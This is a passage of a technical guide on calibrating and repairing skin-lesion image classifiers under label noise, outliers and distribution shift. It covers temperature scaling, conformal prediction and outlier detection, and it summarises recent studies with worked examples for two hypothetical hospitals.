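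### Choosing a remedy

| Type of shift | First choice | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some diagnoses are more or less common | Multiply the probabilities by w(y) | Strong in theory, if each disease looks the same and the probabilities are reliable |
| Familiar kinds of photograph are more common | Weights with early stopping, or removing some of the others | Good that weights fade in long training; mixed on how much they gain |
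| New kinds of photograph | Broad pre-training, two-step fine-tuning and realistic augmentation | Good on average, but results vary widely between data sets |
| A misleading feature | Retrain the last layer on balanced groups | Good on standard benchmarks, if someone can identify the groups |
| Different labelling | New labels, or the hospital as an extra input | Strong in theory, with few experiments |
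| Unknown new hospital | A pre-trained network with plain training on several hospitals | Strong for photographs, weaker for sensor data |

Whichever remedy it chooses, hospital B should compare the resulting model with a plainly trained one on labelled photographs that it did not use for the remedy. With 400 labelled photographs, it could retrain the last layer on 200 and test both models on the other 200. A test set of that size can reveal serious harm, but not a difference of one or two percentage points.

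## Checking and repairing confidence

A remedy for wrong labels, outliers or shift can make a model more accurate and still leave its probabilities wrong. Suppose hospital B accepts the model's diagnosis whenever its confidence is above 0.9 and sends every other case to a dermatologist. Then no doctor checks a melanoma that the model calls a mole with confidence 0.95. Engineers usually repair the probabilities after training, without changing the network's weights.

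### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues proposed the standard repair in 2017:

1. Set aside labelled photographs that the network has not trained on. These are the calibration set.
2. Run the network on them and record the scores z for each diagnosis.
3. Find the number T, the temperature, that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on the calibration set when it divides every score: p(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).
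4. Divide the scores of all new photographs by the same T.

Suppose a model classifies photographs as either melanoma or atypical mole. In each of ten calibration photographs, the logit for the model's chosen diagnosis is 3 higher than the other, so its confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95, but only eight of the ten answers are right.

| T | Confidence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.649 |
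| 2 | 0.82 | 0.501 |
| 2.16 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.513 |

The loss is lowest at T = 2.16, where confidence equals accuracy. This temperature lowers the confidence for a new photograph from 0.998 to 0.94 if the lead is 6 points, and from 0.73 to 0.61 if the lead is 1 point. The order of the diagnoses stays the same, so accuracy does not change. If the model is overconfident about acne and underconfident about melanoma, a single temperature cannot correct both errors, because acne needs a higher T and melanoma a lower one.

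The temperature of 2.16 is right for new patients only if the calibration photographs resemble theirs and have the right labels.

### Wrong labels in the calibration set

Suppose that 20% of the labels in a larger set of such photographs are swapped at random. The model now agrees with 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the labels. The best temperature rises to 3.98 and the confidence falls to 0.68, although the model is still right 80% of the time.

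*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a thesis by Penso (2025), measures this on medical images. The networks had trained on correct labels, but 20% of the calibration labels were wrong. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on correctly labelled test images for one type of network, averaged over three runs:

| Images | No scaling | Scaling on wrong labels | Scaling with noise correction | Scaling on correct labels |
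|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 2.7% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 1.9% | 11.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Bowel tissue | 13.1% | 11.9% | 2.1% | 1.9% |

On skin lesions and X-rays, ordinary temperature scaling made the probabilities much worse. More flexible methods, which fit a separate number for each class or a whole matrix, did even worse on the skin lesions, at 18.8% and 14.9%, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely.

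Penso's correction, in the fourth column, uses the fact that label noise changes the measured accuracy in each confidence bin but not the confidence. Let A be the true accuracy in a bin, Ã the measured accuracy, τ the rate of symmetric noise and c the number of classes. The model can agree with a recorded label in two ways. Either the model and the label are both right, or both are wrong and the label happens to be the model's wrong answer. A wrong label falls on any particular wrong class with probability 1/(c − 1), so:

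Ã = (1 − τ) A + τ/(c − 1) × (1 − A)

Solving for A gives:

A = (Ã − τ/(c − 1)) / (1 − τ − τ/(c − 1))

With ten classes, 20% noise and a measured accuracy of 74%, the true accuracy is (0.74 − 0.022)/(0.8 − 0.022), or about 92%. If the mean confidence in this bin is 0.90, the model looks 16 points overconfident but is 2 points underconfident. The engineer then chooses the temperature that makes the gaps between confidence and corrected accuracy as small as possible. This requires knowing the noise rate, but not which labels are wrong.

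The correction also magnifies chance errors, because it divides by 0.778. In a bin of 100 photographs, the standard error of the accuracy grows from 4.4 to 5.6 points. If the engineer wrongly assumes 15% noise instead of 20%, the corrected accuracy is 87%.

The transition matrix corrects measured accuracy for confusable-class noise. Suppose hospital A records 18% of melanomas as atypical moles and makes no other errors. Of 50 photographs that the model calls melanoma, 37 carry that label. Dividing 37 by 0.82, the fraction of melanomas labeled correctly, gives about 45 true melanomas, so the accuracy of these predictions is about 90% rather than the measured 74%.

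Estimating the matrix from the noisy training data is riskier. Penso tried this with the same noise in the training and calibration labels. On chest X-rays with 5% wrong labels, the corrected scaling had an ECE of 12.9% with the estimated matrix and 4.3% with the true one, compared with 5.7% for ordinary scaling. More than 60% of these X-rays belong to a single class, "no finding", and there is no reliable way to estimate the matrix from such unbalanced data. On skin lesions with 20% noise, corrected scaling with the estimated matrix had an ECE of 5.4%, which was better than ordinary scaling (12.3%) but worse than the unscaled network (3.5%).

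Hospital A can avoid the problem by fitting the temperature on the 400 photographs its dermatologists audited, as long as the network was not trained on them. Refitting the temperature on correct labels would also show how much of the underconfidence Khan and Misri found came from the scaling.

### Unreliable annotators and real disagreement

*LWCal* (2026), a method for tabular data, deals with unchecked calibration labels by giving less weight to examples whose labels contradict the model's score. It uses a more cautious fallback when the data contain many contradictions. The weighting is similar to small-loss selection and probably shares its weakness. When the model is confidently wrong, a correct label also contradicts its score, and giving that example less weight hides the overconfidence that calibration should remove.

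*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) corrects the ECE of two-class models using several noisy annotations. It estimates the noise rates from the same annotations, and its error bounds include the uncertainty in those estimates. According to the paper, recalibrating a model to agree with its annotators can make it less well calibrated to the true labels.

Majority votes can make a model overconfident. Suppose 70% of dermatologists would call a certain kind of lesion melanoma and 30% would call it an atypical mole. A majority vote labels every such lesion melanoma, so temperature scaling pushes the confidence towards 1, although a randomly chosen dermatologist would agree only 70% of the time.

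Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, compared ways of fitting the temperature on the CIFAR-10 test pictures, each labelled by about 51 people. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) against randomly drawn votes from these people. Scaling on majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and an ECE of 4.3%, only slightly better than the unscaled network's 5.0%. Scaling on one randomly chosen vote per picture gave a temperature of 3.14 and an ECE of 1.5%, as good as using all the votes. One vote per picture is enough because the share of dissenting votes over thousands of pictures is the same as in the full set, and a single temperature depends only on such averages.

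Tao and colleagues also tested on skin images, but they simulated the dermatologists' votes from a table of how often each diagnosis is confused with another. Real dermatologists may disagree differently on individual lesions.

Their approach counts a dissenting vote as part of the truth, while Penso's counts it as an error. Penso's approach is better for questions a test can settle, such as whether a lesion is melanoma, which a biopsy can confirm. When no test can settle the question, such as whether a sentence is offensive, the split among annotators is the better target.

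### Calibration after a shift

Fitting the temperature at hospital A does not ensure that the model is calibrated at hospital B. Suppose that after scaling, both confidence and accuracy are 85% at hospital A. At hospital B, yellow light lowers accuracy to 65% but confidence only to 82%, so the model is 17 points overconfident. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues showed that temperature scaling often fails even under a moderate shift, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026).

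Recalibration can also remove underconfidence that would have been useful later. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image models with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016.

When the researchers damaged the photographs with blur, noise and other effects, the older models' ECE rose with the severity of the damage, but the newer models' ECE fell. A shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which at first brings an underconfident model closer to calibration. The invented figures below show how recalibration can then do harm:

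| Photographs | Accuracy | Original confidence | Gap | Recalibrated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Mild shift | 0.75 | 0.72 | −0.03 | 0.82 | +0.07 |
| Severe shift | 0.50 | 0.53 | +0.03 | 0.66 | +0.16 |

Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling can worsen calibration under distribution shift. At the two highest severities, it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of EVA by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no scaling. It also worsened EVA's calibration on ImageNet-V2, the newly collected test set. For an older ResNet and a vision transformer, scaling still helped on both natural shifts that the researchers tested.

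Hospital A should not expect a newer model to have this built-in caution. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 10,015 skin images and damaged the test images, ECE rose along with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet probably came from pre-training on huge numbers of similar images.

### Lowering confidence in advance

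Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners, different staining and other regions. For single models, the best repair was to add images unrelated to the task to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images. They used photographs of textures, such as fabric or bark, for every task, including mammogram classification. Ordinary temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as a method designed for shift.

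Foreign images probably help by raising the temperature, since the model should not be confident about any of them. But the same temperature also lowers the model's confidence on ordinary photographs. On several tasks, the models that were best calibrated on shifted data had a noticeably higher expected calibration error (ECE) on data like the training data.

Training can also lower confidence. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing with a penalty on very certain predictions. When they trained models from scratch and did not scale the outputs afterwards, this gave the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks. It brought no consistent benefit once they scaled the outputs. Models that started from a large pre-trained model were better calibrated on shifted data than models trained from scratch, whatever repair the researchers used, and this advantage was not due to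 their larger size.

These repairs determine how cautious the model is before anyone knows how large the shift will be. If hospital B's photographs closely resemble hospital A's, the model will be underconfident and send too many patients to a dermatologist.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, often trained from different random starting values. If three networks estimate the probability that a lesion is melanoma as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the ensemble's estimate is 0.7. Networks that have learned different features are likely to disagree more on unfamiliar photographs, so the ensemble's confidence falls without anyone adjusting it.

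The order of averaging and scaling affects an ensemble's calibration. Suppose each of three networks has a mean confidence of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time. Averaging their probabilities might raise accuracy to 84% and lower mean confidence to 0.77, since an ensemble can never be more confident than its members are on average. The ensemble would then be 7 points underconfident. Scaling it after averaging removes the underconfidence, whereas scaling only the members leaves it in place to offset some of the overconfidence that shift can cause.

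Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off in ensembles of three. Scaling each member first gave better calibration on shifted data, while scaling the ensemble worked better on ordinary data. Ensembles beat single models on both kinds of data. Foreign images in the calibration set often made ensembles worse, perhaps because they further lowered confidence that was already low enough.

In August 2026, Lehmann and colleagues found that temperature scaling helped much less on satellite images. They trained small classifiers on top of 16 frozen image models and added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Under medium cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. The models pre-trained on satellite images had an average ECE of 0.400, and a temperature fitted on 400 clear images left it at 0.403. Models pre-trained on everyday photographs had a lower ECE, but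 scaling did not help them either (0.241 before and 0.251 after).

Ensembles of five classifiers helped somewhat under medium cloud. For one image model, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 under medium cloud but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. All five classifiers used the same frozen model, so they received the same distorted representation and probably made similar mistakes. Roschewitz and colleagues built their ensembles from whole networks of several designs, which can disagree more. The cloud was also a much harsher test than most changes of hospital.

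Lehmann and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, a statistical model that averages over many plausible fits instead of using one. It roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A model's calibration on clear images was almost useless for predicting its rank under cloud.

The most reliable repair after a shift is to fit a new temperature on labels from the new setting. Without labels, hospital B can still compute the model's confidence on its photographs, but it has to estimate accuracy. Penso describes a way to do this from the model's accuracy at hospital A and the measured difference between the two hospitals' images. Hospital B could also weight hospital A's photographs to resemble its own, but Penso points out that this usually overestimates accuracy, which hides overconfidence. Labelling 200 random photographs from hospital B would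 measure accuracy with a margin of error of about 7 points, small enough to detect the 17-point gap in the earlier example.

### Conformal prediction

A hospital may prefer a short list of possible diagnoses to a single answer with a probability. Conformal prediction produces such lists and guarantees how often they contain the right diagnosis. For a target of 90%:

1. Give each of n calibration photographs a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct diagnosis.
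2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new photograph, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 19 calibration photographs, q is the 18th score. If q is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. A lesion with probabilities of 0.60 for melanoma, 0.30 for atypical mole and very little for the rest gets the list "melanoma, atypical mole".

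The guarantee holds because a new photograph from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance that its score is among the lowest 18 is 90%. That chance does not depend on how good the model is, but a poor model produces long lists.

The 90% is an average over patients, so the lists could contain the right diagnosis for 92% of other lesions but only 70% of melanomas. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that an unlucky set can give poor coverage, the share of patients whose list contains the right diagnosis. With 19 calibration photographs, about one set in twelve gives coverage below 80%. With 1,000, coverage nearly always lies between 88% and 92%.

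### Conformal prediction with wrong labels or shifted data

Random label errors make the lists much too long. Penso replaced 20% of the calibration labels with labels drawn at random from all the classes, and set a target of 90%. The table gives the average number of classes on a list:

| Data | Correct labels | Noise ignored | Noise corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1.1 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
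| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 6.5 | 50.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 16.6 | 502.6 | 20.9 |

The list lengths in the third column can be calculated directly. With ten classes, about 82% of the recorded labels are still correct, since a random draw sometimes picks the right class. To include 90% of all recorded labels, the lists must also cover another 8%, which are wrong. The wrong labels are spread evenly over nine classes, about 2% each, so this takes about four extra classes per list. The lists then contain the true class 99.9% of the time, but they include about half the possible diagnoses, which makes them of little use to a doctor.

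The correction again uses the noise rate. A list of average length s contains a random label with probability s/c, so:

coverage of recorded labels = (1 − τ) × coverage of true labels + τ × s/c

For lists averaging 1.1 of 10 classes, the threshold should cover 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 74% of the recorded labels, not 90%. Penso adds a safety margin to turn this estimate into a guarantee, which makes the lists in the last column slightly longer than those in the second. The margin is 4.3 percentage points with 5,000 calibration photographs. By the same formula, it is almost 10 points with 1,000, which would raise the target from 90% to nearly 100%. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) instead cleans the calibration labels first. Its lists were shorter at every calibration set size from 500 to 9,500 examples, and coverage stayed above 90%.

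Wrong labels can also make the lists too short. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) explains that the guarantee applies to the recorded labels, and carries over to the true ones only if, at the chosen threshold, the lists cover true labels at least as often as recorded ones. Hospital A's data could violate this condition. If the model has learned the doctors' habit of recording certain melanomas as atypical moles, it will easily match the recorded label in those cases. The threshold will then be too strict, and some lists will omit "melanoma" when they should include it. Majority votes have a similar effect. Tao and colleagues cite work on dermatology data in which the coverage of lists calibrated on majority votes fell up to 10 points short of the target.

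Shift removes the guarantee, because a photograph from hospital B is no longer equally likely to take any place in hospital A's ranking. A change in how common each disease is can lower coverage. If coverage is 70% for melanomas and 92% for everything else, the total is about 90% when a tenth of patients have melanoma and 81% when half do. A separate threshold for each diagnosis solves this case, provided that each disease looks the same at both hospitals and there are enough calibration photographs of each. If the images have changed, hospital B needs a new calibration set. The length of the lists is not a reliable warning of shift, since a model that is confidently wrong produces short ones.

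### Confidence in a chatbot's answers

A chatbot's confidence needs to be checked separately from its base model's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open language models on multiple-choice questions before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. That training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but raised the ECE by 13.1 points, and the usual chat format raised it by another 2.7.

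They also showed each model a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Depending on the wording of the question, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. Presenting the chatbot's answer as the user's is therefore a simple way to get a better estimate, but the estimate is still not reliable enough for medical advice.

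### A checklist

Choosing the calibration data:

- Use a random sample of patients from the place where the model will work, with labels that an expert has checked.
- Leave out photographs that played any part in training or in choosing when to stop. Keep some labelled photographs aside to test the repair.
- If only unchecked labels are available, use the noise correction with rates from an audit. Without an audit, leave the probabilities as they are.
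- If the only change is in how common the diseases are, fit the temperature on the old data first and then adjust for the new frequencies.
- Repeat the calibration when the hospital changes its camera or updates the model.

What to report:

- Mean confidence minus accuracy, with its sign, next to the ECE and the number of bins.
- The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Unlike the ECE, it also penalises a model that gives every patient the same vague answer.
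- Accuracy among the predictions that the hospital would accept without a doctor, for example those above 0.9, and how many of them there are.
- For conformal lists, the average length and the coverage for each diagnosis.

When not to rely on confidence:

- The images have visibly changed and nobody has labelled a sample from the new setting.
- Setting aside the least confident predictions does not make the rest more accurate. Under heavy cloud, Lehmann and colleagues gained almost nothing by dropping the least confident 10%.
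- The patient may have a condition that is not on the list. Neither a temperature nor a conformal list can help there.

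## Handling several faults at once

Many remedies treat high loss or low confidence as the sign of a fault. A melanoma labelled acne, a scabies photograph and an ordinary mole from an unfamiliar scanner can all produce such a result. The melanoma needs a new label, the scabies photograph does not belong among the ten diagnoses, and the mole should stay in the training set unchanged. A method tested on only one of these cases may mishandle the others. The faults can also make each other worse, as wrong labels and distribution shift do.

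### Wrong labels can reverse accuracy on the line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels can reverse the usual pattern, called accuracy on the line, in which models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data. They fine-tuned about 400 pre-trained networks to recognise five kinds of site in satellite images, varying the width, learning rate and regularisation. In 90% of the training images, the kind of site went with a particular region of the world, so the region was a misleading feature. They added label noise at a rate of 50% and compared accuracy on familiar images and on images from a later period.

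| Training | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|
| No label noise, all labels fitted | Positive |
| Label noise, all labels memorised | Negative |
| Label noise, not all memorised | Positive but weaker |
| Label noise, no link between region and site | About zero |

The third row covers networks that were stopped early, more strongly regularised or narrower. Among networks that have memorised their labels, the one that scores best at hospital A could therefore be a poor choice for hospital B.

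Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a theorem about linear classifiers. Some features carry the true signal, and the shift changes only the rest, which are irrelevant. Memorising wrong labels makes the classifier put weight on the irrelevant features. On familiar data these features vary at random and their effects mostly cancel. But a shift that moves many of them in an unfavourable direction can make a correct prediction wrong.

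Suppose a melanoma has a score of 2, where anything above 0 counts as melanoma, and the classifier gives each irrelevant feature it uses a weight of 0.1. If the new scanner moves each of these features by 0.5 against its weight, 30 features lower the score by 1.5, and the answer stays right. With 60 features the score falls by 3, and the classifier misses the melanoma. The theorem gives a lower bound on the chance of such an error:

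P(error) ≥ 1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

Here k is the number of irrelevant features the model uses, τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, γ measures how directly the shift opposes the weights, C is the largest score of any example on that side, and σ is the random spread of the shift. The bound holds only when C is at most τγk, so it covers predictions without a large safety margin.

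When some labels are wrong, more training data can make a classifier less accurate on shifted data. At a fixed noise rate, a larger training set contains more wrong labels, and memorising them spreads weight over more irrelevant features. The classifier also learns the signal better, so its accuracy on familiar data rises. In a simulation with one useful feature, 299 irrelevant ones and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data, whereas with correct labels they raised both.

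Sanyal and colleagues simulated a harsh shift, using the trained classifier's own weights to build one that opposed them. Shifts caused by a real scanner are not designed that way. As the team turned the simulated shift away from this worst direction, the relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data gradually became positive again.

### Wrong labels strengthen misleading features

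Label noise also makes a network more likely to rely on a shortcut such as a ruler. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, start from the idea that, among the solutions that fit every label, training tends to settle on the one with the smallest weights. A rule based on rulers is simple, but the network has to memorise each photograph that contradicts it, which requires larger weights.

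Suppose the ruler indicates the right diagnosis in 950 of 1,000 photographs, and the lesion does so in all of them. With correct labels, a network that uses the ruler has to memorise 50 exceptions, while one that uses the lesion has to memorise none. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the two networks have to memorise 230 and 200 exceptions, so the advantage of the lesion rule shrinks from 50 photographs to 30. In general, the advantage is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η), where n is the number of photographs, γ the share in which the ruler is right and η the noise rate. If the lesion rule is much harder to learn, an advantage of 30 may not be enough for the network to learn it instead of the ruler rule.

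More data helps in this analysis, since the advantage grows with n. The result probably differs from that of Sanyal and colleagues because the kind of shift is different. Qiao and Low test on rare combinations, such as a melanoma without a ruler, and don't change the irrelevant details. A new scanner may change both the combinations and the irrelevant details, so neither result shows whether more partly mislabelled data would help hospital B.

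Qiao and Low also measured the effect on real photographs with 10% of the labels wrong. The table gives accuracy on the worst group when classifying birds on misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds) and hair colour (CelebA). Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss.

| Method | Waterbirds, clean | Waterbirds, 10% wrong | CelebA, clean | CelebA, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
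| Plain training | 86.7% | 61.4% | 88.1% | 63.1% |
| Group DRO | 84.9% | 61.9% | 87.6% | 63.0% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 87.0% | 58.8% | 88.0% | 59.3% |

Getting a tenth of the labels wrong lowered plain training's score by about 25 points, while changing the method made a difference of at most four. On coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation had clearly beaten plain training under label noise, because its penalty reverses the training signal once a prediction becomes too certain, which hinders memorising. It did not have that advantage on photographs. Correcting labels would probably help hospital A more than choosing among remedies for shift.

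### A difficult source can look like wrong labels

Methods for handling wrong labels can also make a model worse at coping with distribution shift. In *Noise-Aware Generalization*, Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) combined a remedy for shift with UNICON, which relabels examples it flags as mislabelled. On VLCS, a benchmark of photographs from four collections, UNICON drew most of the examples it classed as clean from one collection and flagged most of another as mislabelled. Photographs from this second, more difficult collection had high losses, and UNICON replaced some of their labels with wrong ones.

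The table gives the average of accuracy on the sources used in training and on a source left out of it:

| Method | VLCS | Cell images |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy for shift alone | 89.5% | 59.9% |
| With UNICON | 85.3% | 59.3% |
| With UNICON, relabelling an equal share of each source | 88.1% | 61.6% |
| With comparison across sources | 90.3% | 61.9% |

The method in the last row works as follows:

1. Train briefly, then separate the examples with low losses from those with high losses.
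2. For each class in each source, average the representations of the low-loss examples.
3. Give each high-loss example the class whose average in a different source is closest to it.

Comparing images across sources removes some misleading similarities. A mole labelled "melanoma" may resemble hospital A's melanomas because the same blue cloth lies behind them, but it can't match hospital C's melanomas for that reason, since they have no blue cloth. On wildlife pictures with 40% wrong labels, 74.3% of the labels assigned this way were right, against 64.3% when images were compared within a source. The gain over using only the remedy for shift was still small on the two data sets in the table.

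Remedies for distribution shift can mistake faulty examples for a neglected group. Distributionally robust optimisation trains for the worst plausible mix of the data, often by giving more weight to examples with high losses because these may belong to such a group. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that this method did relatively poorly and was unstable on large real data sets, partly because it is sensitive to outliers. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) describes the same weakness. If 8% of hospital A's labels are wrong and 3% of its photographs are foreign, a version that trains on the tenth of photographs with the highest losses could train almost entirely on faulty examples.

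The method in *DORO* ignores a small share of the examples with the highest losses, which may include rare but correctly labelled cases such as pink melanomas. If the source of each image is recorded, giving each camera or hospital a fixed weight is safer. These weights do not depend on the loss, so if 2% of a camera's labels are wrong, those examples still make up 2% of that camera's total weight.

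### Detecting outliers after noisy training

Wrong training labels make outliers harder to detect in use, even if the training set contains no outliers. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 outlier detectors on 396 classifiers. With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than 5%. Uniformly random label errors did more damage than human errors at the same rate, although the classifiers' accuracy was similar. This is probably because a network cannot learn which pictures to be unsure about when any picture can be mislabelled, so it becomes unsure about all of them.

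Much of the difficulty in detecting outliers with a classifier trained on noisy labels comes from the classifier's mistakes. The highest softmax probability had a median AUROC of about 50% for separating misclassified ordinary pictures from outliers, which is no better than guessing. The detectors that coped best with noisy labels compare a picture's representation with those of the training pictures, without relying on the predicted class. Two of them did well on one network design but sometimes did worse than guessing on others. Stopping training early helped almost all the detectors.

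A method that restores accuracy does not necessarily restore detection. Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, applied the same nearest-neighbour detector to networks trained in different ways on CIFAR-10. These are the average AUROCs on six sets of outliers:

| Training | 10% symmetric | 50% symmetric | 40% human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy for wrong labels | 93.1% | 88.4% | 92.9% |
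| Co-teaching | 68.7% | 56.4% | 60.7% |
| DivideMix | 86.7% | 92.6% | 91.5% |
| Learned transition matrix | 96.1% | 93.4% | 89.7% |

The transition matrix helped with symmetric noise but not with human errors, perhaps because human errors depend on the individual picture. Co-teaching scored only 58% even with clean labels, so label noise cannot be the main cause of its poor results. The networks in the first row were trained to give similar representations to pictures with the same label, which may itself help a nearest-neighbour detector.

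Al Azad and Ibrahim's method, NOODLE, combines a correction for wrong labels with a penalty on the parts of a representation that do not fit a small number of shared directions. It reached 97.2% with 10% symmetric noise. With human errors it reached 93.8%, less than a point above training without a remedy.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, found equally large differences between methods of similar accuracy. In May 2026 they compared methods for wrong labels on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, using the energy score to detect outliers. The table omits a seventh method, which was only 58.4% accurate:

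| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, near outliers | AUROC, far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 74.6% | 47.8% | 56.6% |
| LongReMix | 75.5% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| DivideMix | 75.6% | 76.8% | 60.4% |
| PSSCL | 77.0% | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| UNICON | 77.6% | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| ProMix | 79.3% | 76.1% | 63.9% |

The most accurate method, ProMix, was among the worse ones at detecting far outliers. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a range of almost 20 points.

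Mao and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call uncertainty collapse. When a network misclassifies an ordinary picture it is unsure of, its scores resemble those for an outlier. For DivideMix, the AUROC for telling such mistakes from outliers fell from about 71% with clean labels to about 50% with noisy ones, even though the network made fewer mistakes.

The effect on overall detection depends on accuracy. If a is the accuracy, the overall AUROC is:

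AUROC = a × AUROC(correct against outliers) + (1 − a) × AUROC(mistakes against outliers)

If the AUROC for correct predictions stays at 90% while the AUROC for mistakes falls from 71% to 50%, the overall AUROC depends on the model's accuracy. It drops from 85% to 80% at 75% accuracy, but only from 89% to 88% at 95% accuracy.

This mechanism cannot explain all of the DivideMix result on CIFAR-100, where the overall AUROC was 60.4% and the accuracy 75.6%. If the AUROC for the network's mistakes was 50%, the AUROC for its correct predictions was only about 64%. Noisy training must also have made outliers harder to distinguish from pictures that the network classified correctly.

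The results on real errors were mixed. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs, RRL had the highest accuracy (85.0%) and the highest AUROC (97.7%). On animal photographs, ProMix was the most accurate at 84.1%, but UNICON was best at detection, with an accuracy of 71.7%.

Mao and colleagues also tried generating artificial outliers near the class boundaries in the representation and training the network to keep their energy scores apart from those of ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10 with 40% confusable-class noise, this raised PSSCL's far-outlier AUROC from 87.5% to 93.7% without lowering accuracy. Detection of near outliers improved less consistently.

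Mixing up a model's mistakes with outliers does a hospital less harm if a dermatologist sees every rejected photograph, since the mistakes need a second look anyway. It matters more if the hospital counts rejections to decide whether a new disease has appeared.

### A new scanner can set off the outlier alarm

If a model was trained on moles but not scabies, its detector should reject scabies but accept a mole imaged by a new scanner. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced a test that includes both kinds of input and counts pictures of known classes in a new style as ordinary. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found this test much harder than the usual one for all current approaches. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that every detector it examined reacted to damaged pictures of known classes.

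Suppose a hospital sets the detector's threshold so that 95% of ordinary photographs from its old camera pass. If only 70% of those from its new scanner pass, the detector rejects 150 of every 500 ordinary photographs a week instead of 25. Resetting the threshold on scanner photographs brings that number back to 25, but the detector then accepts more photographs of scabies.

Some of these rejections may be useful. *ImageNet-OOD* distinguishes detecting new classes from detecting failures. In failure detection, it is right to reject an input from a known class if the model would have misclassified it. Zhang and colleagues found that data augmentation improved detection with and without the change of style, so it is reasonable to try augmentation before changing the detector.

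### Repairing the skin data in order

Suppose hospital A has 10,000 training photographs, 1,000 of them from a new scanner that hospital B uses for all its patients. Of the 10,000, 800 have wrong labels and 300 are foreign images, of which 60 show scabies and the rest are easier cases such as referral letters. None of the studies above tested a full sequence of repairs on such a mixture, so the order below is an inference, though experiments support some of the individual steps.

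| Step | What to measure afterwards | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Label random check samples from both hospitals | Rates of wrong labels and foreign images | The effect of wrong labels in test sets |
| 2. Take out duplicates and foreign images | How many of the removed images were rare examples | Search tools, on skin images |
| 3. Correct labels, one camera at a time | Error rate in a new random sample | Relabelling by source, on other images |
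| 4. Train and stop early | Accuracy for each diagnosis on each camera | Early stopping, on satellite images |
| 5. Add an outlier detector | Rejections among correct predictions, mistakes and foreign images | Detection after noisy training, without a new scanner |
| 6. Fit the temperature | Confidence minus accuracy at hospital B | Harm from scaling to outlier detection |

Hospital A can reuse the 400 photographs from its audit if the dermatologists review them again with "none of the ten" as an option. They can expect to find about 12 photographs that fit this option, besides the 32 wrong labels. Hospital B needs a random sample of the same size. Software should not choose the photographs for either hospital. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023) left the label errors in public test sets uncorrected, because fixing only those that its search tool had found would favour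 models similar to the tool. Neither sample should be used for training.

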